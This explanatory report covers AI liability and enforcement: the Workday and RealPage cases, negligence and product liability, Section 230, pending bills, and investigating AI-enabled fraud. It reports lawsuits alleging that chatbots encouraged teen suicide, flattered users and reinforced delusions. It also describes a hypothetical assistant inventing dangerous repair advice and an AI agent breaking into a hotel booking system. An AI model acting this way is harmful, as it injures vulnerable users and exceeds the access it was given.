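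In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, finding that Workday's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The applicants now want to represent nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

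Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to refuse those classes and to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer switches on and configures the features and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the applicants' expert could not analyse age because the data did not record it. The judge is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

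The missing age data could be a serious problem, since a disparate impact claim requires a comparison between groups. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This point is weaker because most applications for any job end that way, so the comparison is little evidence of whether the software lowered older people's chances.

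If Workday wins the 10 November motions, the applicants could still sue individually, but few people can afford an expert to examine an algorithm over one lost job. If Mobley's agency theory also fails, they would have to sue the employers, who may know little about how the software ranked applicants. The theory would let them sue the company that understands the tool. It would also expose a developer to claims over decisions by thousands of customers, but only decisions its product helped make.

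### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which NetChoice lists as the answer to biased hiring, closed its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

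The most important federal action of 2026 for automated decisions came in April, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The final rule, which took effect on 21 July, removes the "effects test" and declares that the Act does not recognise disparate impact, a position the Bureau had never taken before, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026). Most of the roughly 64,500 people and organisations that commented on the proposal opposed it.

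The administration gives a legal reason and a practical one. The legal reason is that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination statute allows disparate impact claims (Winthrop & Weinstine, 2026). The credit law also lacks the wording about effects that the Court relied on when it allowed such claims in employment and housing. The practical reason, which the executive order emphasises, is that the doctrine treats unequal results as evidence of discrimination and so pushes businesses to consider race to protect themselves. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument in its lawsuit against New Jersey's own disparate impact rule, claiming that the rule forces lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026).

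Critics reply that the effects test had been in the credit regulation since 1977 and that Congress intended it. The NCLC, a consumer law group, points to 50 years of agreement among Congress, courts and regulators, including the CFPB under three earlier administrations. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second lawsuit to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

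The argument from the statute's wording is serious, and the courts may accept it. The practical argument is weaker, at least for lending models. Unequal results are only the first step in a disparate impact case, and a lender can defend a factor that predicts repayment if no fairer factor works as well. A lender that stops using the default rate of an applicant's college and looks more closely at the applicant's own finances has not treated anyone differently because of race.

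Despite the retreat, Mobley can still use disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court has upheld it for housing. But claims over car loans, credit cards and student loans depend on the credit law. Private borrowers can still ask a court to reject the Bureau's reading of that law, though it protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith. If Earnest's model were in use today, the federal government would have no case over it unless someone had intended the discrimination, and Massachusetts would have to rely mainly on its own law.

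Perault and a16z cite existing civil rights laws as a reason not to write new ones for AI, but federal agencies have stopped enforcing the part best suited to automated decisions. This seriously weakens the claim that existing civil rights law is enough. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October. That rule does not fill the gap, because it helps only people who have a discrimination claim to begin with.

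The FTC may also discourage companies from correcting biased models. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the agency argued that an AI company could deceive consumers by secretly steering its system away from accurate answers for ideological ends. It gave compliance with Colorado's AI law as an example and suggested that federal law might preempt, or override, such a state law where the two conflict. Colorado had by then repealed its rules against "algorithmic discrimination", as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

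The deception theory is sound when a company promises neutral answers and secretly slants them, but it is hard to decide what counts as slanting. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC objects that the FTC wrongly assumes any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate. If the warehouse's hiring software rejects good workers because they once raised children, correcting it would make it more accurate. Under the FTC's proposal, however, a company that clearly discloses its model's aims may avoid the charge of deception.

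### RealPage and rents

Competition law has produced the largest payments. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, so landlords break it if they agree on rents, but not if they independently charge the same rent. RealPage sold software that recommended rents to competing landlords. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that the software's use of those landlords' confidential data violated section 1 and that the company also violated section 2, which bans monopolisation. The department also alleged that some features limited rent cuts and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

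Under the settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. It could still train its models on that data, but only if the data was at least 12 months old. RealPage would also redesign the features that held rents up, accept a court-appointed monitor, and help the government with its case against landlords. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *New limits for a rent algorithm*.

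The limit on training data restricts how a company builds a model, and a16z would presumably object if a legislature imposed it on every developer. Here it is still use-based regulation, because it binds one company that the government accused of breaking an existing law. But it shows that enforcing a general statute can restrict development considerably.

Tenants began filing class actions over rent pricing in late 2022 against RealPage and about 50 large property owners and operators. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, and two other landlords settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million.

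The defendants in the renters' settlements denied wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement website, the court did not decide who was right. The settlements therefore do not establish when landlords who follow the same program's recommendations have made an unlawful agreement. Before the courts had resolved this question, New York and California passed laws in October 2025 restricting shared pricing algorithms, New York for rents and California for prices generally.

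## Who pays: user, deployer or developer

The renters who sued over RealPage could seek damages from both the software company and the landlords because they alleged that all of the defendants had joined one unlawful agreement. Someone injured by an AI system usually has to show separately why each company is liable. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful its developer has to be. Courts are mostly applying negligence and product liability law, which judges developed for products such as cars, drugs and machinery.

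### Negligence

Suppose a tool-rental shop in Fresno, California, puts an AI assistant on its website, built on a model it licenses from a large developer. A customer asks why his rented saw keeps jamming, and the assistant tells him to take off the blade guard. He does, and badly injures his hand. His damages for medical bills, lost earnings and pain come to $1 million.

To win a negligence claim, the customer must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The shop clearly had a duty to take reasonable care for his safety, since it rented him a dangerous tool and advised him on using it. The developer never dealt with him, but since a 1916 case about a collapsing car wheel, American courts have held manufacturers responsible to strangers who use their goods.

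Breach means falling short of reasonable care. The shop never gave the assistant the saw's manual or tested it with safety questions. The developer knew from its own tests that the model sometimes invented repair instructions, but did not tell the businesses renting it. The customer's injury clearly counts as damage. To prove causation, he has to show that he would have left the guard on if the assistant had answered properly, and that his injury was a foreseeable result of the carelessness.

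AI developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate what their systems will do, as Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents*. However, the customer only needs to show that bad safety advice was foreseeable, not the exact sentence. He has a bigger problem if both companies tested thoroughly and one bad answer still got through, because neither was negligent and he bears the whole loss. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* therefore questions whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents that remain risky even when companies use them with reasonable care.

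The grandmother in the voice-clone case has a weaker claim than the man with the saw because she lost only money. American courts are reluctant to make careless companies pay strangers for purely financial losses, partly because the number of claims could be unlimited. Under existing law, she would often be unable to recover her losses from the AI's creator, despite Bessent's principle that creators should be liable for what they build.

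### Whether software is a product

A product liability claim concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. The customer could allege a design defect, for example that the model should have refused to recommend removing a safety device. He could also allege a failure to warn that the model's repair advice was unreliable.

Product liability is often strict, but in design cases many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless. California helps plaintiffs more, because once they show that the design caused their injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

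These rules apply only to products, which traditionally means physical goods, not services or ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopaedia and become so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book, but remarked that software might be a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot resembles both the book and the software, since it is software that gives advice.

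According to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), some courts now avoid deciding whether software as a whole is a product and instead ask whether a particular feature works like something the law already covers, such as a warning or a safety mechanism. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* raises the difficulty that an AI system can change after release, so it has no fixed design to judge. But most chatbots change because the developer releases a new version, and a court can judge the version the injured person used.

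A plaintiff may not need software to be classified as a product. In lawsuits over social media addiction, a California judge dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 but let negligence claims continue, as she recounted in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The classification matters most when a company has taken reasonable care and its software still injures someone.

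### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether an AI chatbot is a product came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. Setzer had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive practices.

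In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that its output was speech.

The headline of a campaign group's account, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), makes the decision sound more final than it was. The judge decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support her claims.

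The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology. By the same reasoning, developers who only rent models to other businesses could be liable to members of the public they never deal with, much as the maker of a faulty brake can be liable to a car's driver.

No jury considered these questions, because the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Judge Conway's ruling does not bind other courts. The lawsuits may still have affected the product. In October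 2025, while they were pending, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations.

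Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), makes claims for defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, they can still pursue the negligence claims. The other claims are for unfair competition, wrongful death and the harm Adam suffered before he died.

In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. A jury might give some weight to the repeated advice. The argument about the terms seems weaker, because a company that knows teenagers use its product can be expected to design it with them in mind.

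In February 2026 a judge coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI, so that a single judge can manage them all. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge could be appointed. The Raines' case does not appear to have reached trial by early December 2026.

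Lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs challenge four features of ChatGPT: its memory of intimate details, its human-like manner, its tendency to agree with users, and the way it prolongs conversations. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions. OpenAI could change some of these features with a setting, but a model's tendency to agree comes largely from its training. A verdict against that tendency would affect how developers train models, even though no legislature had regulated training.

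### When a user commits a crime

A company can argue that someone else's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the injury. Courts often accept this argument, but not when the company was careless because it failed to guard against the risk of that crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock on the front door of a block of flats, despite a series of burglaries, can be liable to a tenant attacked by an intruder.

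The same principle applies to Perault's hammer. A shop that sells one to a man who is shouting that he will kill his neighbour may have to compensate the neighbour for any injury, because the law holds suppliers responsible for giving a dangerous object to someone they have reason to think will misuse it. Hardware shops usually know nothing about their customers' plans, whereas a chatbot company may hold months of a user's conversations, although its staff may not have read them.

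In a Florida lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to throw out the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument would be much weaker if OpenAI's software had flagged the conversations as threatening and staff had ignored the alerts.

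One of the 12 coordinated California cases also concerns a victim who was not the user. First County Bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. She never agreed to OpenAI's terms and could not have misused its product, so two of the company's defences against the Raines do not work against her estate. The estate still has to prove that the conversations contributed to the killing and that OpenAI owed a duty to someone who was not its customer. California's ban on the autonomy defence still lets both sides present evidence on causation.

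In the voice-clone case, the grandmother probably faces bigger obstacles to a claim against the small voice company than proving causation. Fraud is the obvious risk of letting strangers clone voices without checking consent, so the caller's crime does not necessarily break the chain of causation. The firm that trained the speech model is further removed from the fraud, especially if its contract required the voice company to check consent.

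### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from liability for their users' posts. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but generally not Facebook.

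The developer seems at least partly responsible for creating the sentence that told the customer in Fresno to remove the guard, which would put it outside Section 230's protection. An AI company can argue that its model merely rearranges material from other people's websites in response to the user's prompt, much as a search engine displays extracts. But a search engine's extract comes from somebody else's page, and the sentence about the guard did not exist until the model generated it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect text a model generates, though the Court did not decide the point. OpenAI has raised Section 230 against the Raines, while Character.AI relied on free speech when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case.

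The voice company has a better argument than most, because the caller wrote the words and the company's software only spoke them. The grandmother could answer that the company created the sound of her grandson's voice, which is what deceived her.

She could also base her claim on the missing consent check instead of the content of the call. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed users' speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. Section 230 did not apply because the parents were objecting to Snapchat's own design. In the social media cases, the California judge rejected the Section 230 defence again in November 2025 and sent three lawsuits to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). AI developers whose models write the text themselves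 will probably find the defence harder to use than those companies, which were displaying other people's posts.

### Dividing the $1 million

If the customer in Fresno wins his negligence case, the jury divides the fault. Suppose his damages are $1 million and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the shop, 30% to the developer and 10% to the customer, who ignored a warning label on the saw. He bears $100,000 himself and can recover the other $900,000. The shop's share is $600,000 and the developer's is $300,000.

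If the shop is bankrupt and has no insurance, the result depends on the state's rule about unpaid shares:

| Rule for the bankrupt shop's share | Developer pays | Customer goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes only its own share | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| California's rule for negligence, if $700,000 of the loss is financial and $300,000 is for pain | $720,000 | $280,000 |
| The developer and customer divide it in proportion to their fault | $750,000 | $250,000 |
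| The developer must cover the rest | $900,000 | $100,000 |

The last rule is joint and several liability, which California applies only to financial losses. The developer therefore owes 90% of the $700,000 in financial losses ($630,000), plus its own 30% of the $300,000 for pain ($90,000). In the third row, the developer was three times as much at fault as the customer, so it takes on $450,000 of the shop's $600,000 and the customer absorbs the other $150,000. The law is much harsher in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, where a customer who was even 10% at fault generally recovers nothing for negligence.

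The developer is a better choice than the injured man to cover the bankrupt shop's share of the damages, because it chose to do business with the shop and could have required it to carry insurance. Joint and several liability puts that share on the developer, which then pays 90% of the damages although it was 30% at fault. This looks unfair to the developer, but without the rule the man would bear 70% of the loss although he was only 10% at fault. The argument is weaker when the developer is a startup, which might go bankrupt too.

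Contracts between companies can shift the loss again. If the shop had promised to reimburse the developer for any claims, it would end up paying the whole $900,000, unless it was bankrupt, which would make the promise worthless.

### Proposals in the United States

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Hawley asked why AI should be treated differently from a defective toy car. One AI developer, Bria AI, supports the bill.

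The bill combines fault and strict liability. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which generally takes the side of defendants, lists the bill's four grounds for suing a developer: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and strict liability for a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. The blog objects that the bill's findings refer to harm from AI systems even though no court had yet held a chatbot company liable. Congress can legislate before courts reach verdicts, but the objection is a fair warning against treating allegations as facts.

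Deployers face less risk under the bill. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), they could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation, but could ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer is available and solvent. That would help the Fresno shop, even though a jury might consider it twice as much to blame as the developer.

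The bill would also apply to injuries that occurred before it became law if the victim sued afterward, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Congress can do this because the constitutional ban on retroactive laws covers only punishment. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, focuses on AI agents. In the Denver example, the hotel chain whose booking system an AI agent broke into could sue the agent's developer without proving that anyone was careless. But the draft may not help the man with the saw, because the assistant gave him advice but took no action.

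Two model bills for legislators from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would go further in some respects. One would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models and allow class actions. The other would treat the developer as the manufacturer and make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. Both would cancel contracts like the one in which the Fresno shop promised to reimburse the developer.

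Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to shield developers from claims over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make when using AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and its limits. NBC News reported that the professionals would remain responsible for their advice, and that the bill would not protect developers who acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

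Suppose a doctor relies on a wrong AI diagnosis that causes $1 million in damages, and the fault is 60% the doctor's, 30% the developer's and 10% the patient's. If the developer is immune, the patient loses the developer's $300,000 share unless state law makes the doctor pay it. Lummis argues that a doctor can check the diagnosis, while a developer cannot examine the patient. This is reasonable for a mistake that a competent doctor would notice, but not for a hidden flaw in the model.

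Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives, immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose information, and a system that gives victims quick relief. Combining the two alternatives could avoid the main problem with immunity, since a fund could pay the $300,000 the patient would otherwise not receive, but someone would have to pay into that fund.

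| Proposal | Standard of fault | Who pays | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, broken promises, and strict liability for dangerous defects | Mainly the developer | Injured people, and federal and state attorneys general |
| CLAIM Act draft | Liability even with reasonable care | The developer of the agent | People harmed by the agent, including third parties |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Strict liability | Developers of the most advanced models | Injured people, individually or as a class, and attorneys general |
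| RISE Act | State law, except that a qualifying developer is immune unless reckless or worse | The professional | The client or patient, under state law |

The Trump administration has supported both sides of this debate. According to The Fulcrum, its March 2026 legislative framework recommended that developers not be held responsible for other people's misuse of their tools and that Congress avoid open-ended liability. Six months later, Bessent called for holding creators liable. The two positions are compatible only if he meant harm that involves no criminal user, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

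Senate Republicans have also considered a general duty of care. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, and would repeal Section 230 after two years. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing another draft that would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

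Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, opposes relying on lawsuits at this stage. He argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers) that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that blocking state law would leave a regulatory vacuum.

Frazier has a point about complicated questions of model design, but a judge can apply strict liability without understanding neural networks, because the court only has to decide whether the system caused the harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will adopt that rule on their own, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

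The case for making developers pay also depends on who can prevent the harm. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is wary of expanding liability but still asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of AI. The Institute for Law & AI argues that responsibility for preventing malicious harm should fall on those best able to protect and compensate victims. In the Fresno case, the shop was best able to deal with the missing manual and the developer with the invented repair instructions, so a rule that always held the same one liable would address only one of these failures.

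### The European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or online. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

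The directive imposes strict liability for defective products, and it makes a defect easier to prove in three ways:

- If the victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
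- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, once the victim shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defence.

If the accident with the saw had happened in Lyon, every company liable for the defect would owe the full recoverable amount. If the shop were bankrupt, the developer would therefore have to pay all the damages, less any reduction for the customer's own fault. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what a liable company owes the victim. The directive lets a small software supplier agree in advance with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer will not seek to recover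 damages from the supplier.

The customer in Lyon might still lose, because the developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the preamble to the new directive likewise excludes information. A program that generates dangerous instructions is probably better seen as malfunctioning, but courts have yet to decide.

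The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover the grandmother's $9,000 or a discriminatory rejection by hiring software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could have helped with such claims. It would still have required fault, but it would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, it would also have let courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output.

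The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not expect agreement on it. Businesses had objected that the proposal overlapped with the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, and the Commission was by then trying to reduce regulation. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. Victims whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive must now rely mainly on national laws, which vary by country.

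### The United Kingdom

British law on software is less clear. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies strict liability to "goods", a word that may not include software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began a review of the product liability rules in 2025.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers who publish statements on how English law applies to new technology, opened a consultation in early 2026 on a draft statement about liability for AI harms. The draft applies the ordinary law of negligence to the people and companies who develop, supply and use AI. Under the draft, an AI system cannot itself be liable because it has no legal personality. The group's statements are not binding, but they can influence judges. In 2019, the High Court adopted the group's reasoning on cryptocurrency.

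Under English law, an employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness without having been careless itself. The draft does not extend this rule to AI, because the rule requires a person to have committed the wrong. If a human adviser at a tool-hire shop carelessly told the customer to remove the tool's guard, the shop would have to compensate him for any resulting injury. If an AI assistant gave the same advice, he would have to prove that someone had been careless in building, choosing or supervising the assistant.

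## Finding the offender and proving the case

The man who hurt his hand in Fresno knows which companies to sue, but the grandmother in the voice-clone case knows only that the caller sounded like her grandson. Suppose the caller works in a call centre in Noida, a city near Delhi, and she sent the $9,000 to his friend's American bank account. The friend converted most of it to cryptocurrency and passed it on. To convict the caller, the authorities would have to notice her complaint, trace the money and the call, obtain evidence in two countries, and prove a charge in court. AI makes some of these steps harder and creates useful evidence for others. Many such cases would fail even if the caller had imitated the grandson without AI.

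### How much AI crime people report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. It received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). AI-related cases made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Victims of "distress" scams, in which criminals imitate a relative's voice, reported losing just over $5 million.

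IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. The total can therefore include a complaint from a man who lost his savings to an "AI trading robot" that never existed, but leave out one from the grandmother if she doesn't realise that the voice was a clone. The FBI reports that investment fraud of all kinds cost victims more than $8 billion, and concludes that many of them do not recognise AI's part in it. The gap between that figure and the AI-related losses doesn't prove this, because some of the other frauds may not have involved AI, but victims have no reliable way to tell. IC3 did not track AI before 2025, so its figures cannot yet show a trend.

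The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual exploitation. American companies must report suspected abuse material when they become aware of it, but they need not search for it. The CyberTipline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, about suspected abuse material in AI training datasets. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that those reports contained no usable information about an offender or victim.

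| Reports involving generative AI in 2025 | Number (each "more than") |
|---|---|
| Amazon: suspected abuse material in training data | 1.1 million |
| Other abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it by uploading a file and typing instructions | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without typed instructions | 145,000 |
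| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was used | 133,000 |

NCMEC's *Generative AI*, a later version of the same page, gives the 2025 total as more than 400,000, apparently because it excludes Amazon's reports. That is still about six times the 2024 figure. The three rows on users, which total 182,000 reports, are the best measure of people using AI to make or possess abuse images. One person can be the subject of many reports, and someone who makes images on a home computer and never uploads them may never be reported.

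Companies also fail to label much of the AI-generated material they send. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had flagged about 11,000. Police need to know which images and videos are AI-generated, because a photograph of a real child may mean that someone is still abusing that child.

### From a complaint to an investigation

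Some victims don't know they have anything to report. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who appeared to be victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them were unaware of it. The grandmother would discover the deception as soon as she called her grandson, but she might be too embarrassed to tell anyone else.

If she does report it, her complaint is one of almost 3,000 that IC3 receives that day. A single loss of $9,000 is unlikely to justify an international investigation. Her complaint is more useful when analysts can connect it to others, for example because several victims sent money to the same account.

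AI can make connections between frauds harder to find. Investigators have long linked frauds by their repeated wording, but the FBI reports that investment scammers now use AI to generate thousands of conversations that each look different. Cloned voices cause a similar problem, since every family hears a different voice. This makes bank accounts and telephone numbers more important, because offenders still have to reuse them.

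In child exploitation cases, the quality of a company's report often determines whether police can act. More than 10% of the industry's CyberTipline reports in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, so NCMEC could not refer them to a particular local force. NCMEC named 12 companies that left out this information in more than half of their reports, including Amazon's AI division, Character Technologies, the image-generation company Invoke AI and Elon Musk's X.AI. Amazon and X.AI had improved considerably by early 2026, which suggests that at least part of the problem was easy to fix.

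### Following the money and the call

The grandmother's best chance of getting her money back is in the first hours after the theft. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen funds before the thief can move them. In 2025 it tried this in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, which the FBI describes as a 58% success rate.

That rate is a poor guide to her own chances, because the incidents involved nearly $300,000 each on average and represent fewer than one in 250 complaints to IC3. Freezing money is also only the first step towards returning it. If the caller's friend bought cryptocurrency the same afternoon, the bank may have almost nothing left to freeze.

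A report can still protect the next victim. In March 2025, an elderly person buying a property in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the account frozen. The following month, an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had received instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. Investigators who find the caller's friend would also have to establish whether she knew where the money came from.

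Tracing the call is harder. The number on the grandmother's screen was probably false. Telephone companies can follow a call back from carrier to carrier, but the trail may end at an internet calling account opened under an invented name. AI changes little about either trail, because the caller needs a bank account and a telephone line whatever voice he uses.

### Prompts, logs and the person behind the account

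The voice-cloning service may hold the best evidence. Its records could include the clip of the student's speech, the words the caller typed, the resulting audio, the time of each request and the payment card used. A jury would find it persuasive if those records showed that someone typed a plea for bail money two minutes before the grandmother's phone rang.

But investigators first have to find out which service he used. She has no recording of the call, so nobody can check it for a watermark, a hidden signal that some services add to their audio. Investigators may learn the company's name only from a card statement or the caller's computer. The logs are therefore more useful for confirming a suspect's guilt than for finding a suspect.

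Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, investigators can require an American service to preserve its records for 90 days, and can extend that once. They can generally obtain the customer's name, payment details and connection records with a subpoena. For the prompts and audio, they normally need a warrant, which means persuading a judge that the records probably contain evidence of a crime. Congress wrote the Act for email and remote data storage, so a company might dispute whether it covers a particular AI tool, but a warrant should avoid most of that dispute.

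Cases fail at this stage when investigators request logs too late. No general federal law sets how long AI companies must keep them. If the service deletes its logs after 30 days and a detective first writes on day 40, they no longer exist. The caller could also run a free voice model on his own machine, which would then hold the only records.

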